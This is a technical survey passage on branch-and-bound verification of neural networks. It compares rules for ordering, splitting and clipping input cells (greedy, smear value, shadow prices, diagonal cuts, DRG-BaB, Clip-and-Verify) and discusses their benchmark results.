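Tighter bounds can also change what a system does. In a simulated collision-avoidance task, a robot chose its actions by their worst-case scores while the other agent's position was uncertain by up to half a metre. The robot was overly cautious with CROWN bounds on the undivided region and took 9 seconds to reach its goal. Greedy partitioning reduced this to 7 seconds, and the robot still avoided the other agent.

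The simulation-guided and greedy algorithms would both be unsound if implemented as printed. Their pseudocode removes a cell from the list and, if the stopping condition is then met, returns the union of the remaining cells without it. In the greedy version, the omitted cell is the one that reaches out furthest. A sound implementation has to put the removed cell back before taking the union.

### Where the greedy rule loses

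Everett and colleagues also ran the greedy rule in their test with 100 bound computations, described earlier. They averaged the error over ten random networks of each kind. The table shows some of their results.

| Network | Bounds | Estimate | Plain rule | Greedy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, one hidden layer | Intervals | Lower bounds | 0.247 | 0.170 |
| 2 inputs, one hidden layer | CROWN | Lower bounds | 0.00134 | 0.00349 |
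| 2 inputs, one hidden layer | CROWN | Box | 0.0123 | 0.0532 |
| 2 inputs, one hidden layer | CROWN | Convex hull | 0.109 | 0.0665 |
| 2 inputs, many layers | CROWN | Lower bounds | 0.000161 | 0.000054 |
| 2 inputs, many layers | CROWN | Box | 0.203 | 0.118 |
| 4 inputs, one hidden layer | CROWN | Lower bounds | 0.560 | 0.500 |
| 4 inputs, one hidden layer | CROWN | Box | 817 | 552 |

The greedy rule has lower error in most rows, but on the smallest network with CROWN bounds its error is 2.6 times as large for lower bounds and 4.3 times as large for the box. Its error is also larger in the same two comparisons when the bounds come from Fast-Lin, another linear relaxation method. Everett and colleagues do not discuss these exceptions.

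They are surprising because the greedy order is optimal for a single lower bound. The overall bound is the lowest of the cells' bounds, so only cutting the lowest cell can raise it. To reach a target B, any order has to cut every cell it meets whose bound is below B. The greedy order cuts only those cells, so no other order can reach B with fewer cuts.

This argument assumes that the network has one output and that cells are cut the same way under both rules. The networks in the test had two or more outputs, so the distance used to pick a cell may weight the outputs differently from the error used to score the result. The two implementations may also have cut cells along different axes. Whatever the cause, the table does not support a general claim that greedy selection is better on small networks with tight bounds.

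### When the order matters

If the property is true and the verifier has time to finish, the order in which it refines cells does not affect how many it produces. It must cut every cell whose lower bound is not above zero, and only those. The bound on the whole domain determines whether to cut it, the bounds on the resulting halves determine whether to cut them, and so on, so every order ends with the same partition after the same number of bound computations. *BaB-ND* (2024), which uses branch and bound to plan robot movements, contrasts planning, which looks for one good solution and benefits from trying promising cells early, with verification, which has to settle every cell.

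This holds only if how the verifier cuts a cell depends on that cell alone. If the verifier uses earlier cuts to choose where to make later ones, refining the cells in a different order can produce a different partition.

The order in which the verifier processes cells affects how much memory it needs. Suppose each cell in the final partition takes 20 successive cuts to reach. If the verifier always takes the newest cell first, it never has more than 21 open cells, because it keeps only the current cell and one waiting half per level. If it takes the oldest first, it works through the partition level by level and ends up with about a million open cells.

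The order in which cells are refined can also determine whether the search ends. If f touches zero at a point in one half of the domain and the other half contains a counterexample, a newest-first verifier may keep splitting cells around that point forever and never process the other half. An oldest-first verifier eventually processes every cell. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) gives oldest-first selection, combined with interval bounds and input bisection, as one way to build a complete verifier.

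The order matters most when the property is false, because one counterexample ends the search, and when time will run out before the list is empty. Verifiers that run on graphics processors can split a whole batch of cells at once, as *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes, so they only have to choose which cells go into the batch.

### Looking for a counterexample first

The best evidence on the order of refinement comes from Oliva, the verifier introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*. Oliva splits neurons rather than inputs, so its subproblems are not boxes, but its argument about order applies to both kinds of splitting.

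Oliva ranks each open subproblem by how likely it is to contain a counterexample:

score = λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p/p_min

Here p is the subproblem's lower bound, p_min is the lowest bound among open subproblems, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, and λ balances the two terms. Every open subproblem has a negative bound, but a very negative one suggests that the true output may also be negative. Depth matters because each split removes some of the relaxation error, so a bound that is still negative after many splits is less likely to be a false alarm.

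The greedy version of Oliva always takes the subproblem with the highest score. A second version uses an idea from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts some poor choices early on to avoid getting stuck. At each fork in the tree, it picks a branch at random with probability e^(−g/T), where g is the difference between the two branches' scores, and otherwise takes the higher-scoring one. The temperature T starts at 1 and falls by 1% each round. With a score difference of 0.2, the chance of a random pick is about 82% in the first round, 22% after 200 rounds and almost zero after 500.

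The tests covered 690 image-classification problems on five networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The baseline used the same bounds and rule for choosing neurons but took subproblems oldest first. On one network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the baseline solved 42 of 173 problems, the greedy version 154 and the annealing version 159. On the smallest network, which classifies handwritten digits, the three solved 96, 95 and 99 of 100 problems.

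When properties were false, the greedy version found counterexamples faster, with median speed-ups of about 2.5 and 3 times on two of the CIFAR-10 networks. When properties held, it took about as long as the baseline, as expected from the argument about order. Individual results ranged from 81 times faster to 50 times slower, so a ranking that favors the wrong part of the tree can greatly slow the search.

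Much of the speed-up may come from going deep early instead of working through the tree level by level, and less from the precise ranking of subproblems. At the default λ = 0.5, depth adds only 0.003 to the score of a subproblem 20 splits deep in a network with 3,172 ReLUs, while the bound adds up to 0.5, so the bound almost entirely determines the ranking. At λ = 1, only depth counts. Yet the average speed-up on a sample of 25 problems stayed between 3.4 and 4.7 as λ varied from 0 to 1.

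A fixed ranking can also keep missing a counterexample. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses a similar score with Monte Carlo tree search, which balances promising branches against rarely visited ones. On 34 problems with known counterexamples, this method failed on several of the harder problems that Oliva's annealing version solved in repeated runs with different random choices.

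These speed-ups may not carry over to problems with few inputs. Many verifiers run a gradient-guided search before any splitting. On these problems, that search probably finds most counterexamples, so refining cells in a good order can only help find the rest.

### Proving as much as possible before time runs out

A partial result may be enough, such as a proof that 90% of a controller's starting states are safe. The verifier should then begin with large cells that are easy to prove safe and leave the worst cells until last, which is almost the opposite of the greedy order.

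*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) applies this idea to controllers that steer by camera images. Each bound there covers 20 time steps of the controller and its surroundings, so bounding a cell is expensive and running single simulations is cheap. The method first runs 1,000 simulations and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the margin at every starting state and how uncertain that prediction is. It then ranks each cell by

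priority = volume × min(predicted margin / W, 1).

The predicted margin is the smallest absolute value that the model predicts in the cell, so cells that clearly violate the property also rank highly. W is the distance between the verifier's upper and lower bounds for the parent cell, used as a guess at how loose the new bounds will be. A cell with volume 0.25, predicted margin 0.2 and W = 1 gets a priority of 0.05. A cell a quarter of that size with a predicted margin of 1.5 gets 0.0625 and goes first. *BernBRS* (2026) also ranks its queue by estimated volume when it approximates the set of inputs that lead to a given target.

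The same model also saves bound computations. If the predicted margin is within one standard deviation of zero, the method cuts the cell without bounding it first. Almost half of the 2n − 1 bounds in ordinary bisection are failed attempts on cells that the verifier later cuts, so skipping all of these attempts, and no others, would nearly halve the work. A wrong skip makes the verifier bound at least two cells where one would have been enough. Neither the ranking nor the skipping affects soundness, because every verdict still comes from a computed bound.

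### Checking only the edge of the domain

For some networks, the verifier can skip the interior of the domain. In *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives*, Liang, Ren and colleagues (2023) showed that bounding the outputs on the domain's boundary is enough if the network is an open map, meaning that when an input moves freely within a small region, its output can move in every direction.

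Suppose the property is that some weighted sum of the outputs stays above zero. The sum cannot reach its minimum at an interior input, because a small move from there could always lower it. The minimum therefore lies on the boundary of the domain, so proving the property on the boundary proves it for the whole domain.

A network is an open map if it meets three conditions:

- No layer is wider than the one before it.
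- Every weight matrix has full rank, so no layer loses more dimensions than its width requires.
- Every activation function is continuous and strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, as sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU are.

Ordinary ReLU doesn't qualify because it maps all negative inputs to 0. The ACAS Xu networks use ReLU, so they don't qualify either, and they also widen from 5 inputs to 50 neurons in the first hidden layer.

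An earlier version of the method, described in *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (2022), required the network to be a homeomorphism, a continuous one-to-one map with a continuous inverse. Such a network needs as many outputs as inputs. To test for a homeomorphism, Liang and colleagues use interval arithmetic to show that the determinant of the network's matrix of derivatives is never zero. This proves only that the network is one-to-one near each point, not over the whole domain. But it also makes the network an open map in the interior, so the method remains sound.

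Liang and colleagues also require the safe set to be simply connected, meaning that any loop inside it can shrink to a point without leaving it. This rules out holes when the network has two outputs, but not when it has three. For example, a hollow ball is simply connected, but a network could map the edge of the domain into the shell and the interior into the unsafe hollow. Convex safe sets, such as boxes, avoid the problem.

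The saving depends on the number of inputs, d, and the number of pieces per axis, N. The whole domain has Nᵈ cells and its edge has 2d·Nᵈ⁻¹, so the edge has fewer only if N is greater than 2d. For two inputs and 100 pieces per axis, the edge has 400 cells and the whole domain has 10,000, the figures in one of the paper's examples. For five inputs and 10 pieces per axis, both have 100,000.

The edge often needs fewer pieces per axis, however, because fixing one input in each cell tightens the bounds. Liang and colleagues tested this on a two-input model of a spiral movement by raising N until the proof succeeded. The edge needed 4 pieces per side and took 221 seconds, while the whole domain needed 7 per axis and took 671 seconds. With N = 1, the edge took 30 seconds and the whole domain 3, so checking only the edge is slower on problems that need little or no cutting. They also tested a cart-pole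 model with 12 inputs, where halving every axis once would make 4,096 cells. A single bound on the whole domain failed, but bounds on its 24 faces succeeded without any cuts, in about two hours.

If the network meets the condition in only part of the domain, the verifier can skip that part and bound the rest, as long as the skipped part does not touch the domain's edge. In one example with 40,000 cells, the determinant test succeeded on 31,473, which left 9,071 to bound, including all those along the edge. On another network, the test took 10 seconds and bounding the remaining cells took 25, compared with 47 seconds for the whole domain.

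## Choosing where to cut a cell

After picking a cell, the verifier has to choose which input to cut. A poor choice leaves both halves almost as hard to prove as the original cell. The steering example from the ReluVal paper, where (2x + 3y) − (x + y) must be at most 20 for x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5], shows how much one cut can matter. Plain intervals give these ranges:

| Cut | Lower half | Upper half | Together | Proves "at most 20"? |
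|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve y | [2, 16] | [6, 20] | [2, 20] | Yes |
| Halve x | [1, 20] | [2, 21] | [1, 21] | No |

After halving x, the verifier still has to cut the cell with x in [5, 6]. Halving y there gives the bounds [4, 15] and [8, 19], which completes the proof with three cells instead of two. One poor cut adds only one cell in this example, but ten levels of useless cuts can multiply the number of cells by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand.

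### The longest edge

The simplest rule cuts the input with the largest width, uᵢ − lᵢ, at its midpoint. It takes one subtraction per input and needs no information about the network. The rule keeps shrinking every side of the cell, so the guarantee that the bounding error goes to zero applies. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) still uses it, halving the widest input whenever a proof attempt times out.

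The rule of cutting the widest input ignores how strongly the network depends on each input, and its choices depend on the units. In one ACAS Xu property, the distance ranges from 0 to 60,760, the two speeds have ranges of 1,100 and 1,200, and each angle has a range of 2π radians, or about 6.3. With these raw numbers, the rule would make 30 levels of cuts to the distance and speeds before it first cut an angle. The inputs therefore need a common scale before their widths are compared.

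A common scale does not always help. Suppose a network computes

f = 2y − y + 0.01x + 0.6,

with separate neurons for 2y and y, x in [0, 10] and y in [0, 1]. The true minimum is 0.6, but plain intervals give a lower bound of −0.4. Halving y raises it to 0.1 in one half and 0.6 in the other, so two cells prove that f is positive. The longest-edge rule cuts x four times first, which settles nothing because x can change f by at most 0.1. It then has to halve y in each of 16 cells and finishes with 32.

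### The smear value

ReluVal avoids this mistake by multiplying each width by a slope. The smear value of input i is

Gᵢ · (uᵢ − lᵢ),

where Gᵢ is an upper limit on the size of the output's derivative with respect to xᵢ anywhere in the cell. In the example above, the smear values are 0.1 for x and 1 for y, so the rule cuts y. The idea comes from Kearfott's work on global optimisation.

ReluVal computes Gᵢ with one backward pass through the network for each cell. The derivative of a ReLU is 1 if the neuron is always active in the cell, 0 if it is always inactive, and somewhere in [0, 1] if it is unstable. ReluVal multiplies these ranges by the weights, layer by layer, until it reaches the inputs.

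The paper's pseudocode multiplies the width by the upper end of the derivative's range, while its formula uses the largest absolute value. As written, the pseudocode would rank an input with a derivative between −5 and −4 below an equally wide one with a derivative between 0 and 0.1. This could make ReluVal slower but not unsound, because any sequence of cuts still covers the whole domain.

ReluVal also uses the backward pass to find inputs it never needs to cut. If the derivative for some input never changes sign in the cell, the output is lowest at one end of that input's range and highest at the other, so ReluVal checks only the two ends. In the steering example, both derivatives are positive, so evaluating the network at x = 6 and y = 5 gives the maximum of 16.

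The smear value measures how much the output can change across the cell, not how loose the bound is. In the steering network, the error of plain intervals at the upper end is the sum of the two widths, whatever the slopes. If x were 4 wide and y were 3 wide, the smear values would be 4 and 6, so the rule would cut y and reduce the error from 7 to 5.5, whereas cutting x would reduce it to 5. Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019) add in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* that Gᵢ may be far above any slope the network has, and that the steepest slope may occur in only a tiny part of the cell.

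### How much the smear rule helped ReluVal

Wang and colleagues measured how much each of ReluVal's main components reduced the depth of the search tree and the running time:

| Component | Reduction in greatest depth | Reduction in average depth | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear tracking | 42.06% | 49.28% | 99.99% |
| Smear rule | 10.65% | 10.85% | 96.04% |
| Checking only the ends of monotone inputs | 0.325% | 0.497% | 16.91% |

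The number of cells can double with each level, so a small reduction in depth can save a lot of time. A 96% saving makes the search about 25 times faster, equivalent to removing between four and five levels from a full tree. The time figure for the smear rule may be a best case, since the text has "up to" before it, though the table's caption gives it as an average. The baseline for that row also cut the inputs in turn, so the experiment does not show that the smear rule beats the longest-edge rule.

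The comparison with Reluplex covers the whole verifier, and the average speed-up of 200 times hides enormous differences between properties. These are five of the ten original ACAS Xu properties, with times summed over the networks:

| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Over 123 hours | 4.1 hours | Over 30 |
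| 2: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring action | 34 | 34.3 hours | 32.6 hours | 1.05 |
| 3: never "clear of conflict" with an intruder ahead and approaching | 42 | 9.7 hours | 5.3 hours | 1.8 |
| 6: "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away | 1 | 61 hours | 47 seconds | 4,729 |
| 9: "strong left" when an intruder is near | 1 | 32 hours | 4.3 hours | 7 |

Reluplex took a total of at least 314 hours on all ten properties, and ReluVal took 49. ReluVal also ran many cells in parallel and used a different bounding method, so these timings are weak evidence that the smear rule itself made verification faster.

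### The slope of the linear bound

A verifier that uses linear relaxation already has a set of slopes, the coefficients aᵢ of its linear lower bound, so it can cut the input with the largest

|aᵢ| · (uᵢ − lᵢ).

This adds almost no computation. Li and colleagues call the rule "smart branching" in their alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial and usually prefer it to cutting the longest edge, although it does not always give better results.

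The formula follows from the linear bound, which is lowest at one end of each input's range. If the verifier halves the range of input i and the slopes stay the same, the bound rises by |aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ)/2 on the half without that end. The bound on the other half can improve only if the smaller cell gives a tighter relaxation, which the formula does not measure.

The rule can therefore fail badly. Suppose two separate neurons both receive x, and the network computes

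f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.1y + 0.3,

with x in [−1, 1] and y in [0, 1]. The true minimum is 0.3. The relaxation replaces the first ReLU with its lower line αx and the second with its chord ½(x + 1). The tightest choice is α = ½, which cancels x and leaves −½ + 0.1y + 0.3, with a minimum of −0.2. The slope for x is now zero, so the rule cuts y again and again. The cell that contains y = 0 keeps its bound of −0.2 forever. The longest-edge rule cuts x at zero, which makes both neurons stable and proves the property with two cells.

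Slopes can also help a verifier choose between cutting an input and splitting a neuron, if the verifier scores both on the same scale. The verifier in *Closing the Loop* uses the gradient of the bound with respect to each input or neuron. *BernBRS* calculates what share of a neuron's width comes from each input. For the steering network's neuron 2x + 3y, where x is 2 wide and y is 4 wide, x contributes 4 and y contributes 12, so their shares are a quarter and three quarters. An input responsible for the whole width would get the same score as the neuron.

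The verifier could instead try every cut and compare the real bounds. With five inputs, that takes ten bounds per cell instead of two, so it saves time only if it makes the tree more than five times smaller. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier rule that chooses an input by repeatedly sampling the network, which also adds considerable overhead.

### Shadow prices

Rubies-Royo and colleagues choose the cut they expect to reduce the relaxation error most. Their verifier describes each unstable ReLU by its triangle and finds each neuron's range [l, u] by solving two linear programs, one for each end. A linear program minimises or maximises a linear function under linear constraints. The shadow price of a constraint is the rate at which the optimum changes when that constraint moves slightly.

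The sides of the cell are among the constraints, so their shadow prices show how fast each neuron's range would shrink if a side moved inwards. In later layers, the triangles change too, so the method carries these rates forward layer by layer. It then estimates the new range [l′, u′] of every neuron after each possible cut, and chooses the cut with the smallest total

Σ max(0, u′) · |min(0, l′)|.

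A stable neuron contributes zero to the total, and an unstable one contributes u′|l′|. This is twice the area of the neuron's triangle, so the rule is meant to minimise the total area of the triangles. For example, a single neuron that computes x + 3y − 2 on the unit square has range [−2, 2], which gives a total of 4. Lowering the upper bound of x to ½ gives [−2, 1.5] and a total of 3. Doing the same for y gives [−2, 0.5] and a total of 1, so the rule cuts y.

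Here is how the four rules score the two inputs in the steering example:

| Rule | Score for x | Score for y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest edge | 2 | 4 | y |
| Smear value | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 × 4 = 8 | y |
| Slope of the linear bound | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 × 4 = 8 | y |
| Shadow prices | 0 | 0 | Tie |

The shadow-price rule ranks all cuts equally because the example has no unstable neurons. The relaxation is already exact, so a verifier using this rule would not need to cut the cell.

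Rubies-Royo and colleagues compared their rule with the smear rule on ACAS Xu. Both rules used the same linear-programming bounds and ran without parallelism, with a limit of three hours per network. The cell counts include cells that the verifier later cut.

| Property | Cells, smear rule | Cells, shadow prices | Time relative to smear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,241 | 4,541 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 464 | 164 | 0.36 |
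| 4 | 84 | 82 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 491 | 369 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 95 | 245 | 1.22 |
| 9 | 947 | 737 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 105 | 63 | 0.77 |

The shadow-price rule also proved property 6 with 1,210 cells, while the smear rule timed out after more than 1,808. Neither rule settled property 7. On property 2, the shadow-price rule timed out on two networks and the smear rule on four.

The shadow-price rule clearly lost only on property 8, which is false on the network tested, so the length of the search depends partly on luck. Among the properties that hold, the shadow-price rule needed fewer cells on every property that at least one rule finished verifying.

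These savings are modest, and they come from a setting that suits the method. Bounding one cell of an ACAS Xu network can require solving up to 600 linear programs, two for each hidden neuron, and solving them also yields the shadow prices with almost no extra work. A verifier with fast linear bounds would have to solve all those programs just to choose a cut, which would probably take more time than it saved.

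### Cuts that are not parallel to the axes

All four rules choose an axis and cut the cell at its midpoint along that axis. But a neuron usually depends on several inputs, so the surface where it switches on or off runs diagonally through the cell. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, cut the input region along such surfaces.

Their example is a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x), which equals max(x, y) on the unit square. The property to prove is that the output is at most 1. The second neuron switches along the diagonal y = x. With cuts parallel to the axes, the cell at the corner (1, 1) always contains part of the diagonal. If that cell is a square of width w, the linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 1 + w/2, so no finite number of cuts proves the property.

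A single cut along the diagonal is enough to show that the output is at most 1. The second neuron is active on one side of the cut, where the output is y, and inactive on the other, where the output is x, and both x and y are at most 1.

The example depends on a margin of exactly zero. If the property were "at most 1.01", about 20 ordinary cells would be enough.

Diagonal cuts create a practical problem, because the pieces are no longer boxes and the bounding method needs boxes. Hjort and Rezine's verifier, DCut, solves this in several steps:

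1. Choose an unstable neuron and take the linear bounds on its input. In the example, both bounds are y − x.
2. Use that expression as a new coordinate, x′ = (y − x)/√2, and add a second one, y′ = (x + y)/√2. In these coordinates, the cut x′ = 0 is parallel to an axis.
3. Solve small linear programs to find the range of each new coordinate on either side of the cut. On the active side, x′ lies in [0, √2/2] and y′ in [0, √2].
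4. Bound the network over this new box, then again over the original box, using the fact that the neuron is now stable.

The last step matters because the new box is larger than the triangular piece it encloses. In the example, the box gives an upper bound of 1.5, which proves nothing. Returning to the original coordinates with both neurons stable gives the exact bound of 1.

In deeper layers, a neuron's lower and upper linear bounds usually differ. When they do, DCut cuts the cell into three pieces: one where the lower bound is at least zero, so the neuron is active; one where the upper bound is at most zero, so it is inactive; and a strip between them where its state is unknown. The three pieces cover the cell, so the method is sound, but it does not always terminate.

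On ACAS Xu, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.53% of instances. In one instance of property 1, it proved the property with 17,532 cells instead of 621,592, and in one instance of property 3 with 64 instead of 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.58% of instances, because every cut requires solving linear programs. It still took less than 10 seconds on about 91% of instances, and averaged 0.69 seconds on those.

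The diagonal cuts may be only part of the reason the trees are smaller. DCut also uses the tighter relaxation from Neurify, ReluVal's successor, and reuses neuron ranges from earlier cells. Hjort and Rezine do not report a version with these improvements but ordinary cuts, so the separate effect of the diagonal cuts is unknown.

### Learning from a failed proof

A failed bound also contains information about where the relaxation is too loose. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses this information to choose the next split. Its method, DRG-BaB, splits neurons rather than inputs.

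When the linear lower bound is negative, DRG-BaB runs the real network at the corner of the box where the bound is lowest. If the output there satisfies the property, the violation exists only in the relaxation, and the method looks for the neurons responsible.

For each unstable neuron, the method measures the gap between the chord and the true ReLU at that input and multiplies it by the size of the neuron's coefficient in the bound. It counts only neurons with negative coefficients, because their error comes from the chord. For positive coefficients, the bound uses the lower line αz, which the verifier can already tighten by adjusting α.

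The neuron with the widest range is not always the one to split. Suppose one neuron ranges over [−2, 18] and has the value 8 at the chosen input, while another ranges over [−4, 4] and has the value 0. The chord's gap is 1 for the first neuron and 2 for the second. If their coefficients are equal, DRG-BaB splits the second, although its range is less than half as wide.

The tests compared DRG-BaB with two other neuron-splitting rules on image classifiers. BaBSR estimates how much each split would improve the bound, while FSB computes the actual bounds for a shortlist of splits. The table gives the mean number of branches, with the mean time in brackets.

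| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10, base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
| MNIST | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

DRG-BaB did extremely well on the deep network. On the wide one, its mean was worse than BaBSR's but its median was slightly lower (4 branches against 5), so a few very hard cases account for the worse mean. FSB made the smallest trees on all four networks and was fastest on three, even though trying several splits takes extra time.

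Another experiment replaced the coefficients of the linear bound with the real network's gradient at the same input. The mean number of branches on the deep network rose from 8 to 310,939. This suggests that a splitting rule should follow the slopes of the relaxation rather than those of the network, because the relaxation is what needs tightening. Whether the same holds for input cuts is untested.

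### Why no local rule guarantees the smallest tree

Every rule so far is local, meaning that it judges a cut by properties of the current cell or by the expected effect of that one cut. Even predicting the next bound perfectly would not guarantee the smallest tree, because some cuts help only when combined with others.

Suppose a verifier uses plain intervals to bound

f = 0.8 + min(x − x, y − y) + 0.1(z − z),

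where separate neurons compute the two copies of each input and all three inputs lie in [0, 1]. The true value is always 0.8, but the interval lower bound is

0.8 − max(width of x, width of y) − 0.1 · (width of z),

which is −0.3 at the start. Halving x alone changes nothing, because y is still 1 wide, and halving y alone fails for the same reason. Halving z raises the bound to −0.25. A rule that tries every cut and keeps the best therefore halves z, and does so again at every later step. The bound approaches −0.2 but never becomes positive. Halving both x and y gives four cells with a bound of 0.2 each, which proves the property. The longest-edge rule needs at most eight cells.

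Looking further ahead soon becomes impractical. With five inputs, there are 5 full trees with one level, 125 with two, 78,125 with three and about 30 billion with four. One safeguard that takes little computation is to cut the longest edge every few levels, regardless of the main rule. Every width then keeps shrinking, so the rule cannot get stuck on one input as in this example, although the tree may still be much larger than the smallest possible one.

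### Learning a splitting rule from past searches

Reinforcement learning can account for a split's later consequences without examining every possible tree of splits. In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz (2025) train a program to choose splits using its experience on related problems for the same networks. The program splits neurons rather than inputs, and it also chooses whether to explore the active or the inactive branch first.

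The program sees each neuron's range, its scores under several existing rules, the depth of the search and the number of neurons still unstable. It first imitates the existing rules and then experiments. After each split, once the search below it is complete, the program receives a penalty equal to

(splits actually made below it) / (2ᵏ − 1),

where k is the number of neurons whose state was still open. The denominator is the largest number of splits that could have been necessary, so the penalty measures the whole subtree and not just the next bound. But it may be a weak signal near the top of the tree. With 40 open neurons, even a subtree with a million splits earns a penalty of only about one millionth.

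Training the learned rule took about two hours and used roughly 5% of the queries. On 170 ACAS Xu safety queries, with a one-hour limit per query, the learned rule solved 147, BaBSR solved 145, and Polarity, which prefers neurons whose range is balanced around zero, solved 143. The learned rule averaged 693 seconds, about 10% less than Polarity's 771. On 2,970 queries about small changes to an input, the learned rule timed out 122 times and Polarity 144 times, and the learned rule's average time was about 6% lower.

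All the rules in this test used the same existing method for the first three splits, so the results do not show whether the program can choose good splits at the top of the tree, where mistakes matter most. The gains are also small, so two hours of training is worthwhile only for someone with many queries to run on the same networks.

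## Discarding the proved part of a cell

A linear bound that fails to prove the property on a whole cell often still proves it on part of the cell. If f(x) ≥ a·x + c throughout the cell, where a·x is short for a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ, then the property holds wherever a·x + c is above zero. Only the points with a·x + c ≤ 0 remain open. The basic branch-and-bound loop still splits the cell and bounds both halves in full, including the part it has already proved.

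### Shrinking the cell to its open part

The open part is a box with a slanted piece cut off, but bounding methods need boxes. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) replace the cell with the smallest box that contains the open part, which they call relaxed clipping.

The new box has a closed formula. Take an input xᵢ with a positive coefficient aᵢ. At every open point,

aᵢxᵢ ≤ −c − (sum of aⱼxⱼ over the other inputs).

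The right-hand side is largest when every other input xⱼ has the value in its range that makes aⱼxⱼ smallest, which is lⱼ if aⱼ is positive and uⱼ if aⱼ is negative. Let Sᵢ be the sum of those smallest terms. If aᵢ is positive, no open point can have xᵢ above (−c − Sᵢ)/aᵢ, so this becomes the new upper end if it is below the old one. If aᵢ is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the same expression becomes the new lower end if it is above the old one. If aᵢ is zero, the range stays the same.

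The formula becomes simpler in terms of the failed bound B, the minimum of a·x + c over the cell. The new width of side i is

min(uᵢ − lᵢ, |B|/|aᵢ|),

measured from the end where the linear bound is lowest. A side therefore shrinks only if its slope score, |aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ), is larger than |B|. Clipping removes most from cells whose bound nearly succeeded, and it shortens the sides that the slope rule would have cut.

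For example, let x and y lie in [0, 1] and let

f = 5x + y + 0.5 − 2·ReLU(x − y).

The true minimum is 0.5, at x = y = 0. The ReLU's input ranges over [−1, 1], so its chord is ½(x − y + 1), and the linear bound is f ≥ 4x + 2y − 0.5. The minimum of this bound is −0.5, which is too low to prove the whole cell. But open points must satisfy 4x + 2y ≤ 0.5, so x is at most 0.5/4 = 0.125 and y is at most 0.5/2 = 0.25. The new box has 1/32 of the original area. Inside it, the ReLU's input ranges only over [−0.25, 0.125], and the new lower bound is ⅓, which completes the proof with two bounds and no cuts. Without clipping, the slope rule needs two cuts and five bounds.

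Relaxed clipping takes only a few operations per input. Once the box has shrunk, the verifier can also tighten every neuron's range by evaluating the saved linear bounds over the smaller box. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, where this takes 0.3 seconds per cell, compared with 10 seconds for recomputing the bounds.

The method weakens as the number of inputs grows. For example, if 100 inputs have equal slope scores and the linear bound is positive on half of the cell, then |B| is 50 times each score, so no side shrinks.

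### Why clipping works better after the cut

Relaxed clipping can fail to shrink a cell even with two inputs. If the linear bound on the unit square is f ≥ x + y − 1, it proves the property on half of the square. But |B| and both coefficients equal 1, so the smallest box around the unproved triangle is the whole square.

Clipping can remove more if the verifier splits the cell first. If the verifier halves x, open points in the right half have x ≥ 0.5 and therefore y ≤ 0.5, so clipping removes half of that child, or a quarter of the square. The left half stays as it is. In other cases, the parent's linear bound is positive throughout one child, and the verifier can drop that child without computing new bounds for it.

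Zhou and colleagues therefore cut each cell first, then clip both children with the parent's linear bound, which remains valid because the children lie inside the parent. On the three benchmarks discussed below, this change of order reduced the number of cells by a further 28%, 18% and 15%, but running times fell by at most 2%.

### Complete clipping

Putting a box around the open part discards the slanted edge. Complete clipping keeps the edge and uses it to tighten the neurons' ranges directly. Suppose a neuron in the last example computes x + y − 1.2. Over the square its range is [−1.2, 0.8], so it is unstable. But x + y is at most 1 at every point in the open part, so the neuron's input is at most −0.2 there and the verifier can treat it as inactive.

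In general, the task is to find the largest value of a linear function p·x + q over the points of the box that satisfy g·x + h ≤ 0. For any β ≥ 0, subtracting β(g·x + h) cannot lower the function's value at such a point. The maximum of

(p − βg)·x + q − βh

over the whole box is therefore a valid upper bound, and each input contributes to it independently. What remains is the dual problem, finding the β that gives the lowest bound.

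This problem has only one variable, β, however many inputs the network has. The bound is piecewise linear in β, and its slope changes only where a coefficient pᵢ − βgᵢ passes through zero, at β = pᵢ/gᵢ. The verifier sorts these breakpoints and picks the one where the bound stops falling and starts to rise, or β = 0 if the bound never falls. With a single constraint, this gives exactly the result a linear-programming solver would find.

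Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons, z₁ = x − 7y + 6 and z₂ = 5x − y − 7, where x lies in [−1, 2] and y in [−2, 1]. Their constraint comes from a neuron split that makes z₁ ≤ 0. Without the constraint, z₂ can reach 5. The breakpoints are 1/7 and 5, and the upper bound on z₂ is

- 5 − 22β for β up to 1/7 (the paper prints this slope as −24, a slip that does not affect the answer)
- 2 − β for β between 1/7 and 5
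- 2β − 13 for β above 5

The lowest point is −3, at β = 5, so the second neuron is inactive throughout this branch. Relaxed clipping gives −2.71, which also proves that the neuron is inactive.

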